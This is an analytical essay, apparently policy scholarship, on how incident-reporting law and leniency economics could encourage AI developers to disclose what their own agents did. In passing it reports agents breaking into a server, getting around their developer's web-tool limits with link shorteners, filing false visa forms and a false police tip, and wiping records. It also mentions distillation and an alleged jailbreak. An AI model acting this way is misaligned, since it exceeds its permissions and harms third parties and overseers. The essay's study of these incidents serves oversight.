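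The permitted uses of a shared indicator are a larger problem for a developer than for a hacked company. Federal agencies may use an indicator to investigate or prosecute offences under sections 1028 to 1030 of the federal criminal code, which cover identity fraud and unauthorised access to computers. If a bank shares an indicator, the suspect is the person who hacked it, but a developer that shares one about its own agent may itself be the suspect. A prosecution over the visa forms seems unlikely, since fraud normally requires intent and Anthropic did not mean to file real applications. The risk of prosecution would be greater for a company whose agent had stolen credentials.

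The bar on regulators gives little protection, because it covers only a company's "lawful activities". The more strongly officials insist that the use of the website was unauthorised, the better Anthropic's argument that it shared an indicator, but the easier it is for a regulator to say that the activity was unlawful and that the bar does not apply.

If nothing in the report qualified, Anthropic would have to rely on ordinary law. The government could still withhold trade secrets from the public, but Anthropic might waive privilege over any legal analysis it submitted. The Act's guidelines include a procedure for telling a company that its submission was not an indicator, but the company would find out only after the government had the information.

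The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 might fit better in one respect, because its definition includes the "misuse of" communications and data systems in violation of the law, which describes a false application more naturally than the 2015 wording does. But Anthropic would have to show that the information concerned the security of critical infrastructure or a protected system, and a few incomplete visa forms may not meet that test.

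CISA 2015 would apply differently to other cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The attack on the university's server clearly involved a vulnerability. The models' use of link-shortening services to get around limits in Anthropic's own web tool probably did too, because the company had set those limits partly to block attacks. The false murder tip in Philadelphia raises the same difficulties as the visa forms. The act may therefore protect a report about a workaround inside Anthropic's own tools more reliably than one about false statements to the police.

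### How far the definitions can stretch

Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call that there is a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI". He also thinks the Act would "absolutely" benefit from an update, for example to cover distillation attacks, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train a competing model.

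Distillation shows why the Act might need updating. An attacker may distill a model through an ordinary account without breaking into anything. If the only wrong is a breach of the consumer terms of service, the Act expressly excludes it from the definition of a cybersecurity threat. The liability shield and antitrust exemption might therefore not cover a developer that warned its rivals about the accounts involved.

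But distillation is an attack on the developer, so adding it to the Act would help developers only as targets, not when they report what their own agents did. In its 2026 paper, the Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. It suggests that Congress could add new methods of attack or make the wording more general, but it does not propose a category for uninstructed actions. To cover the visa forms clearly, Congress would have to protect descriptions of what an AI system did outside its instructions, whether or not it threatened anyone's computer security. Congress could take the wording from the October definition of a control incident.

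A wider definition would make it safer for a developer to warn other developers, but the warning could still be used in court if the agent's victim sued.

### Flaws that a patch may not remove

Cybersecurity disclosure assumes that someone can describe a flaw precisely and fix it. A public catalogue gives each known software vulnerability its own number. The maker issues a patch, customers install it, and the details can then become public at fairly low risk.

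*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) draws on a workshop of security, AI and legal specialists to explain how AI flaws differ from ordinary software vulnerabilities. An AI flaw often comes from a complicated interaction between the training data and the training method. Removing it may be impossible, or may require expensive retraining that can make the model worse at ordinary tasks. The flaw may exist in one customer's version of a model but not in another's. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. For example, someone wearing sunglasses may defeat a facial recognition system without meaning to attack it.

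Some of the problems behind Anthropic's incidents are easier to fix than others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two tendencies in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Engineers can close a test's unintended route to the internet much as they would patch a server. Anthropic had already published descriptions of the two tendencies in earlier models. Training can reduce them, and Anthropic says many of the behaviours in its January case have changed considerably in later models.

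Such tendencies can also be measured as rates. After the January attack, Anthropic asked the model about the machine it had broken into. According to SC Media, 79% of the model's answers described the machine as a target built for the exercise, and the other 21% described it as a real machine that the exercise included. If a model oversteps its limits once in 10,000 tasks, a customer that runs 50,000 tasks a month should expect about five such events a month, or two or three if retraining halves the rate.

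A software company can patch a flaw and largely end its exposure, but an AI developer that reports a harmful tendency in its model in January may still be selling a model with some of that tendency in June. Anyone harmed in June could use the January report to show that the developer knew. That is a reason to give the report more legal protection, but not a good reason to protect the developer's conduct, since customers bear the risk for as long as the tendency remains.

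It also supports adding recipients. A hospital that uses the model cannot retrain it, but can stop it from sending emails or changing records without approval. Telling the maker is often enough for software, but the maker of a model usually knows about its behaviour first, so the warning needs to reach customers.

The Japan AI Safety Institute considers existing incident-response frameworks inadequate for AI because people may be unable to observe why a system made a decision or to control its abnormal behaviour. An organisation that cannot tell how far a problem extends may shut down more than it needs to. Early, detailed reports would help customers avoid that.

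### A market with few developers

There are only about five leading AI developers, so readers may be able to identify a company even if a report leaves out its name. An agency also cannot promise a developer anonymity when the other party to the incident is free to speak publicly. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request, but the State Department and the Philadelphia police identified themselves.

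Weak anonymity is a reason to set firmer legal limits on how others may use a report, but not to limit the developer's liability, because being easy to identify does not make a company less responsible.

The small number of developers also makes sharing easier to organise. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for learning and prevention, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated government body. Five developers could share near misses at a weekly meeting, which would be impossible for the roughly 300,000 organisations that CIRCIA may cover.

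AI developers would need antitrust protection to share warnings with each other comfortably. Suppose one developer tells the others that a new training method makes agents more likely to hide their mistakes, and three of them then delay products that use it. Customers might suspect an agreement to restrict competition. The antitrust exemption in CISA 2015 might not cover such a warning. A narrow exemption for technical information about model behaviour would help, as long as it excluded agreements on prices and release dates.

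### Details that could help attackers

Someone could learn from a detailed incident report how to cause the same harm. Software companies reduce this danger by publishing after a patch is available, but an AI developer may have no complete fix to wait for. The details may also expose other organisations. Anthropic said it had left them unnamed and described each case only briefly, partly to avoid revealing weaknesses in those organisations' systems.

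Because the technical details could be misused, a developer could give the full account only to a secure government office and the organisation whose system was exposed. It could give other developers enough to test their own models, and publish only a general description. If the incident led to a lawsuit, the developer would not have to withhold evidence from the court to keep instructions away from criminals, because a judge could seal the technical details and still let the victim's lawyers and experts read them.

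Outside researchers can't check a report that is kept secret, so the recipient needs technical staff who can tell a dangerous flaw from a trivial one.

### Costs that a ban on lawsuits would leave in place

In June 2026, days after Anthropic unveiled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them, for reasons unrelated to any lawsuit. IBM's *Anthropic dispute tests future of frontier AI access* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer while it worked out how to comply. The company said the government was worried about a possible way around some of the model's cybersecurity protections.

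The warning came from Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive personally told the Treasury secretary that Amazon's researchers had used prompts to extract restricted information from Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find. The security specialist Katie Moussouris reviewed Amazon's paper and said it did not describe a jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix a jailbreak.

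A developer that watched this happen would have reason to fear what its own reports might lead to. Anthropic's stock market filing lists licensing restrictions as a risk, according to the Hindustan Times. Such filings include many risks that never materialize, but the June order had already been issued.

In the earlier comparison, reporting cost a company $20 million if the law protected its report, and silence cost $26 million, so the company reported. Now suppose that the government has a 5% chance of ordering a model offline once it learns of the flaw, and that the order would cost the developer $500 million. The cost of reporting rises by $25 million to $45 million, while the cost of silence rises by only $5 million to $31 million because an unreported flaw has only a 20% chance of emerging. The developer therefore stays silent, even though the law protects its report from plaintiffs.

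Protection from regulation would therefore have to take a different form. A government will not promise to ignore a model it believes is dangerous, and the public would not want it to. But it could promise developers that report their own flaws a chance to respond and propose a fix before it issues an order, except in an emergency. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with an order in June, according to a source who spoke to Fortune. If a fair hearing cut the chance of an order from 5% to 1% for developers that came forward, reporting would cost $25 million, and the developer would again do better to report.

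## Whether protection weakens care, and how it could be abused

A developer that expects lenient treatment after reporting an incident may spend less on preventing one. Economists have studied this problem mainly for pollution and corporate crime. Their best-known result, from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), is that a government can persuade people to report the harm they cause without making them noticeably less careful. To do so, it must set the fine for those who report slightly below what they would have paid on average if they had stayed silent and risked being caught.

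### What a report should cost

Suppose a flaw in an AI agent would do $100 million of harm to other companies, and the developer would be liable for all of it. If the developer says nothing, there is a 20% chance that the flaw becomes known anyway. Leaving aside reputation and any extra penalty for concealment, silence costs the developer $20 million on average. The developer would therefore report the flaw if its liability after reporting were $19 million.

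Before the flaw existed, the developer could have bought a $5 million safeguard that cuts the chance of such a flaw from 50% to 20%. If each flaw costs the developer $20 million, the safeguard saves 0.3 × 20 = $6 million, so the developer buys it. If developers who report flaws pay $19 million instead, the safeguard saves $5.7 million and the developer still buys it. If they get full immunity, the safeguard saves the developer nothing, so the developer doesn't buy it, even though it would have prevented 0.3 × 100 = $30 million of expected harm. The developer stops buying the safeguard once the payment for a reported flaw falls below about $16.7 million.

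The government also gains, because it does not have to investigate companies that confess. The developer exchanges a possible loss for a certain but smaller one. If it dislikes risk, it might pay $22 million to avoid a one-in-five chance of losing $100 million, and the discount could then be a little smaller.

The same arithmetic applies to protection for the report, which does not set an amount to pay but lowers r, the chance that liability follows a report. If r falls to 10%, a report costs the developer $10 million on average and the safeguard saves only $3 million, so the developer reports flaws but no longer buys the safeguard. A law can therefore weaken care even when it leaves liability for the conduct formally unchanged. Reputation reduces this danger. In the earlier comparison, silence cost $26 million and a protected report $20 million, so the safeguard saves $7.8 million without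 protection and $6 million with it, and the developer buys it in both cases.

Early reports can also limit the damage. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, points out that polluters who stay silent pay for a clean-up only if the authorities catch them. Suppose a flaw does $100 million of harm if the developer hides it, but $70 million if a report leads to early repairs.

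| Rule | Does the developer report? | Does it buy the safeguard? | Expected harm ($m) | Harm plus cost of safeguard ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | No | Yes | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 25 |
| Reporters pay $19m | Yes | Yes | 0.2 × 70 = 14 | 19 |
| Reporters pay $10m | Yes | No | 0.5 × 70 = 35 | 35 |
| Reporters pay nothing | Yes | No | 0.5 × 70 = 35 | 35 |

A modest discount works best here, and full immunity does worse than no protection. Immunity would do better than no protection only if early repairs removed more than half the harm. They might do so for stolen passwords, which their owners can change within the hour, but are unlikely to for stolen model weights, because nobody can make the thief give back every copy.

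Kaplow and Shavell's rule preserves the existing incentive for care, which may be too weak. In the example, the developer would pay at most $6 million for a safeguard that prevents $30 million of harm. A government could correct this by raising the penalty for concealment. If a developer that hid a flaw owed five times the harm, silence would cost it $100 million on average, and it would still report the flaw if reporting cost $99 million. The safeguard would then save the developer nearly $30 million.

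### Where AI developers may not fit the model

Kaplow and Shavell assume that whoever causes the harm can pay for it. Suppose a developer with $300 million in assets and insurance causes $5 billion of harm. However large the fine, staying silent costs the developer at most 0.2 × $300 million = $60 million on average, so the penalty for reporting can't exceed that if the developer is to have a financial reason to report. The developer will then take about as much care as it would to avoid a $60 million loss. The largest developers could pay for most accidents, but a small one, or a contractor that builds tests for a large one, might not.

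The developer may also have to decide whether to report before the size of the harm is known. If an agent copies a customer's passwords, the developer may not learn for months whether anyone used them. A price based on an early estimate would reward the developer for reporting while the damage still looked small. The law could tie the price to the harm that eventually occurs, but the developer would then lose the certainty that made reporting attractive. Near misses are less difficult because they create little liability, so fully protecting reports of them should do little to weaken care.

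The chance of discovery also differs between incidents on public websites and those on internal networks, and a developer often learns what that chance is only after the incident. Feess and Walzl, in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, analyse offenders who privately learn how likely they are to be caught and then decide whether to confess.

Suppose half of a developer's flaws have a 5% chance of emerging and the other half a 35% chance. The average is still 20%, so without protection the developer still buys the safeguard. If reporters pay $19 million, the developer reports the visible flaws and hides the others, which cost it $5 million each on average. A flaw now costs it $12 million on average, so the safeguard saves only $3.6 million and the developer doesn't buy it. At $30 million per report, the developer would buy the safeguard again and still report the visible flaws, but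 it would also still hide the others. Feess and Walzl likewise find that the best discount shrinks as offenders' chances of being caught become more varied, at least if those chances are spread evenly. A discount generous enough to get developers to report incidents on internal networks would be far too generous for incidents that outsiders can see.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often AI incidents come to light, so a legislature can only guess at the right discount. It may have to revise that discount as inspectors and outside researchers get better at finding incidents.

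### Companies that avoid looking

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people know what they have done, but a developer may have to search millions of agent transcripts to find out. Full liability can leave the developer worse off for having searched. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) gives the example of the Coors brewery in Colorado, which carried out a costly review in the 1990s and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the review.

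Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, pointed out in 1994 that a company makes its own punishment more likely when it investigates and reports its employees' crimes. Under strict liability, it may do better not to look. Arlen (2012) argues in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* that the federal rules on corporate fines reduced the fines too little to change this, especially for large companies whose managers had taken part in the crime. Crimes by publicly held companies lasted as long after the rules took effect as before, which is consistent with Arlen's argument, though other things could explain it. In 1999 the Justice Department began encouraging prosecutors not to charge companies that cooperated, a much larger reward than a reduced fine.

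A discount for reporting does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the developer in the example has bought its safeguard, so there is a 20% chance that its logs contain evidence of a flaw, and searching them costs $1 million. A flaw costs the developer $20 million on average if it never looks for it and $19 million if it reports it. Searching therefore saves an average of 0.2 × $1 million = $0.2 million, which is less than the search costs, so the developer doesn't search. Searching would be worthwhile only if a reported flaw cost less than $15 million, but then the developer would no longer buy the safeguard.

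Charging developers more for flaws that emerge without a search avoids this problem. If such a flaw costs the developer $150 million instead of $100 million, the average cost per flaw without a search is $30 million. A reported flaw can then cost $20 million. The search saves 0.2 × ($30 million − $20 million) = $2 million, and the safeguard still saves $6 million, so the developer pays for both. Arlen and Kraakman reached a similar conclusion in 1997. They favour high penalties, with reductions for companies that police themselves, but would leave even those companies with substantial liability.

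A regulator would still have to know which companies had investigated themselves. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest looking at how the regulator found the violation, because an investigation leaves documents. In their example, regulators catch 30% of companies that investigate themselves, and find a revealing document in 70% of those cases. They catch 15% of companies that do not investigate, and find such a document in only 20% of those cases. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when there is a document and eight times the harm when there is none, both kinds of company face an expected fine equal to the harm, so a company no longer loses by investigating.

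That policy would be hard to defend in public, because a memo showing that a developer knew about a danger would reduce its fine, while a jury would probably hold the same memo against the developer. The policy would also reward developers for producing paperwork that resembled an investigation. But an AI regulator could still use the idea by treating a developer's search of its old transcripts as a reason for leniency, and by asking developers that have reported nothing how hard they have looked.

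### When carelessness pays

The harshest criticism of leniency concerns companies that profit from the harm they do. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models a company that can run a harmful activity until the authorities detect it. The chance of detection is 40% in each period. The company can voluntarily adopt a compliance programme that raises this chance, and in return the government cuts the fine by 10% for every five percentage points the programme adds, up to 40%.

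If the fine takes two-thirds of the profit from the activity, the company chooses a programme that raises the chance of detection to 60%. The misconduct then lasts 1.7 periods on average instead of 2.5. But because the fine is smaller, the company nearly triples the harmful activity during that time, and total harm rises.

| Share of profit taken by the full fine | Expected harm with no programme | With the programme the company chooses | With 60% detection made compulsory and no discount |
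|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 7.1 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| One-third | 13.1 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| One-sixth | 15.6 | 15.6, since the company declines | 11.2 |

The discount reduces harm only in the middle row, and compulsory detection does better than the discount in every row. Admati and colleagues give the real example of American power plants, which must report certain pollutants every hour and face penalties if they have no system for doing so. An equivalent for AI would be a duty to keep standard logs of what AI agents do.

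These results apply less directly to accidents. The developers whose agents broke into other companies gained nothing from the break-ins, but they may have gained from the haste that led to them, for example by skipping proper isolation during testing to release a model sooner. Admati and colleagues find that when a company has only one chance to profit from misconduct, a discount for compliance programmes never reduces the harm and may increase it, because early detection cannot shorten misconduct that is already over. A race to release a model first might be such a case.

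Masaki Iwasaki's model, described in *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, is more favorable to leniency. A manager decides whether to commit a crime, and the board decides whether to investigate. Moderate leniency toward the company gives the board a reason to investigate, so the manager is more likely to face prosecution and commits fewer crimes. Excessive leniency protects the share price so well that the manager, who owns shares, has less to fear, and crime rises again.

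The models differ mainly in whom the misconduct benefits. In Iwasaki's model, the misconduct harms the company, so the board wants to catch the manager responsible. In the model of Admati and colleagues, shareholders profit from the misconduct, and they can encourage it by adjusting managers' pay or promising to cover their personal fines. Leniency is therefore safer when an engineer has broken a developer's own rules than when the developer's leadership chose to skip a precaution. A regulator cannot determine which of these happened from a report that reveals only what the agent did.

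Miller's estimate that leniency reduced the number of new cartels gives some reassurance, though that policy left companies liable to their customers.

### Reports timed to beat the press

A developer could keep quiet about an incident until a journalist calls, then report it that afternoon. If the call raises the chance of exposure from 20% to 90%, staying silent would then cost $90 million on average. A developer that can still report for $19 million would save an average of $71 million by doing so.

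The damage to care is worse. A developer that expects a warning before every exposure can report only the one in five flaws that are about to emerge and stay silent about the rest. Each flaw then costs it 0.2 × $19 million = $3.8 million on average, and the safeguard saves it about $1.1 million. Protection that is available until just before exposure therefore weakens care almost as much as immunity would.

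Kaplow and Shavell propose shrinking the discount as evidence accumulates. The EPA's 1995 policy went further, requiring companies to disclose a violation within ten days of discovering it and before the government or a plaintiff prompted them. Some American prosecutors have moved the other way. In May 2026 the US attorney in Manhattan offered not to prosecute or fine companies that report their own fraud, even if the press has already exposed it. The offer, described by Admati and colleagues, requires companies to make reasonable efforts to compensate victims.

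If a developer can no longer qualify for protection once an outside researcher has contacted it, it gains nothing by adding the details that only it knows, such as why the agent acted as it did. A small reduction in the penalty for late but complete reports would preserve some incentive. To enforce the cutoff, the agency would also have to establish when the developer first heard that someone was asking questions, and developers would have reason to dispute the date.

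### Floods and decoys

Protection can produce too many reports. Suppose a developer sends an agency 2,000 reports a month about agents that slightly exceeded their instructions, and one report mentions stolen passwords on its fourth page. If the agency's staff can read only 500 reports a month and choose them at random, they have a 25% chance of reading that one. Either way, the developer can later say truthfully that it told the government. AI models now make such reports very cheap to produce in bulk.

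Even honest reports can cost more than they save. An agency has to process every report, but without reports it would pursue only the cases it discovered. Kaplow and Shavell's formula implies that, with a 20% chance of discovery, reporting saves the agency money only if an investigation costs more than four times as much as handling a report. The warnings in AI reports may justify the extra expense, but not for every trivial event.

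An agency could set a minimum severity for reports, require a standard summary that states the worst known consequence, and withdraw protection from a developer that knowingly obscured that consequence. A minimum would hide small harms that add up, so the agency would need monthly totals of the events below it. Developers might also rate everything as severe to avoid losing protection.

A company can also use a single report to distract inspectors from a worse violation, as Stafford's point about minor violations suggests. Pfaff and Sanchirico add that it might even invent a violation for this purpose. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority still examines people who admit minor offences, though less often than those who admit nothing. Only people who confess to the gravest offences escape examination, because they have nothing worse to hide. An AI regulator could likewise keep inspecting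 developers that report only near misses, but the inspections would take up staff time, and developers would lose one of the rewards that led polluters to come forward.

### Ordinary evidence under a protective label

If the law keeps reports out of court, a developer has a reason to label as much material as possible as part of a report. It could copy routine logs into an appendix, or have engineers begin their emails with the words "prepared for the incident report". The cyber insurance industry shows that companies will go to great lengths to get this kind of protection.

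After a breach, an insured company usually gets help from firms its insurer has chosen. *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* finds that insurers negotiate prices with these firms in advance, punish poor service by withholding future work, and give most of the work to a minority of firms. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) reports that lawyers restrict access to the documents investigators produce. The study combined expert interviews with data on commercial relationships and tested its findings in an online workshop.

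Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, who also worked on that study, report that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend better defences and limit the investigators' direct contact with the client. Some lawyers insist on investigators who have never worked with the client's network, presumably because a court is less likely to treat their work as ordinary maintenance. Lawyers also limit who inside the company can read the conclusions, and frequently refuse to give insurers anything in writing. This makes it harder for the insurer paying for the investigation to learn which defences work.

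The two papers share some authors and evidence, so they are not independent confirmation of each other. But lawyers still openly give similar advice. Mondaq's *Cyber Incident Response*, law-firm advice from June 2026, recommends that companies consider hiring investigators through their lawyers to help preserve privilege. The evidence supports better protection for candid written findings, but also suggests that companies would claim any new protection as broadly as courts allowed.

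Schwarcz and colleagues propose making materials from an investigation confidential whether or not a lawyer took part, so that engineers could write freely. In return, the company would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. For an AI developer, this could mean keeping the engineers' discussion of what went wrong confidential but handing over the agent's logs, instructions and permissions. Labels would matter less, because the developer would have to disclose the same evidence whatever it called the file. But someone has to write the list of required evidence, and it may soon be out of date.

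Insurers could also encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major AI claims, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests. A developer that has lost $50 million has a strong reason to supply one. But giving the report to an insurer might waive privilege, so without legal protection a cautious lawyer could advise the developer to delay the claim until any lawsuits were over.

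### Reports without repairs

A developer might report a flaw, receive the discount on its liability and leave the flaw unrepaired. Suppose a repair costs $8 million, and without it there is a 30% chance that the flaw causes another $100 million of harm. If the developer could report the second incident too and again pay only $19 million, the repair would save it an expected 0.3 × $19 million = $5.7 million. That is less than the repair costs, so the developer has no financial reason to make it.

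Refusing a second discount is not enough to make the developer pay for the repair. The developer would stay silent about the second incident, at an average cost of $20 million, and the repair would save $6 million, which is still less than it costs. But the agency now knows from the first report where to look. If follow-up inspections raise the chance of discovering the second incident to 40%, silence costs an average of $40 million, the repair saves $12 million, and the developer pays for it.

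Inspectors need enough access to check whether a company has actually made the repairs it promised. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. Inspectors may also have to decide what counts as a repair when retraining reduces a harmful tendency without removing it. A developer required to limit what its model can do could lose customers.

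*The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post summarising the Admati paper, warns that granting a company leniency for a programme that only looks effective makes misconduct more profitable without improving detection. A law could avoid this by granting leniency in stages, withholding part of it until an inspector has tested the repair. Developers would then have to wait longer to learn what penalty they faced after reporting, and some would decide not to report.

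### Keeping victims in the dark

When reports are confidential, protecting the report can in practice protect the conduct too. The delivery company whose booking records an agent wiped may assume that its own software failed. If the developer reports the accident to an agency in confidence and nobody tells the delivery company, the developer remains liable in theory but will never receive a claim, so the accident and the report both cost it almost nothing. A developer that expected this would have no more reason to buy a safeguard than one with full immunity.

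A combined reporting law could deal with most of this by requiring a separate notice to victims. It could also start the time limit for suing on the day the victim receives the notice, so that the developer would gain nothing by sending it late. A developer may have a good reason to wait, for instance if the notice would reveal a weakness that other agents or criminals could still exploit. The agency could decide whether to allow a delay and when it must end, since the developer would benefit from a long one.

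Notifying victims makes reporting more expensive for the developer. If victims can then prove their case from their own records, no rule about evidence will protect the developer, so the law has to make concealment more expensive instead. It could require only developers that hid what they knew to pay a multiple of the victims' losses. Victims of an honest developer would still receive full compensation. The penalty would do little to deter a developer that could not pay even the original claim.
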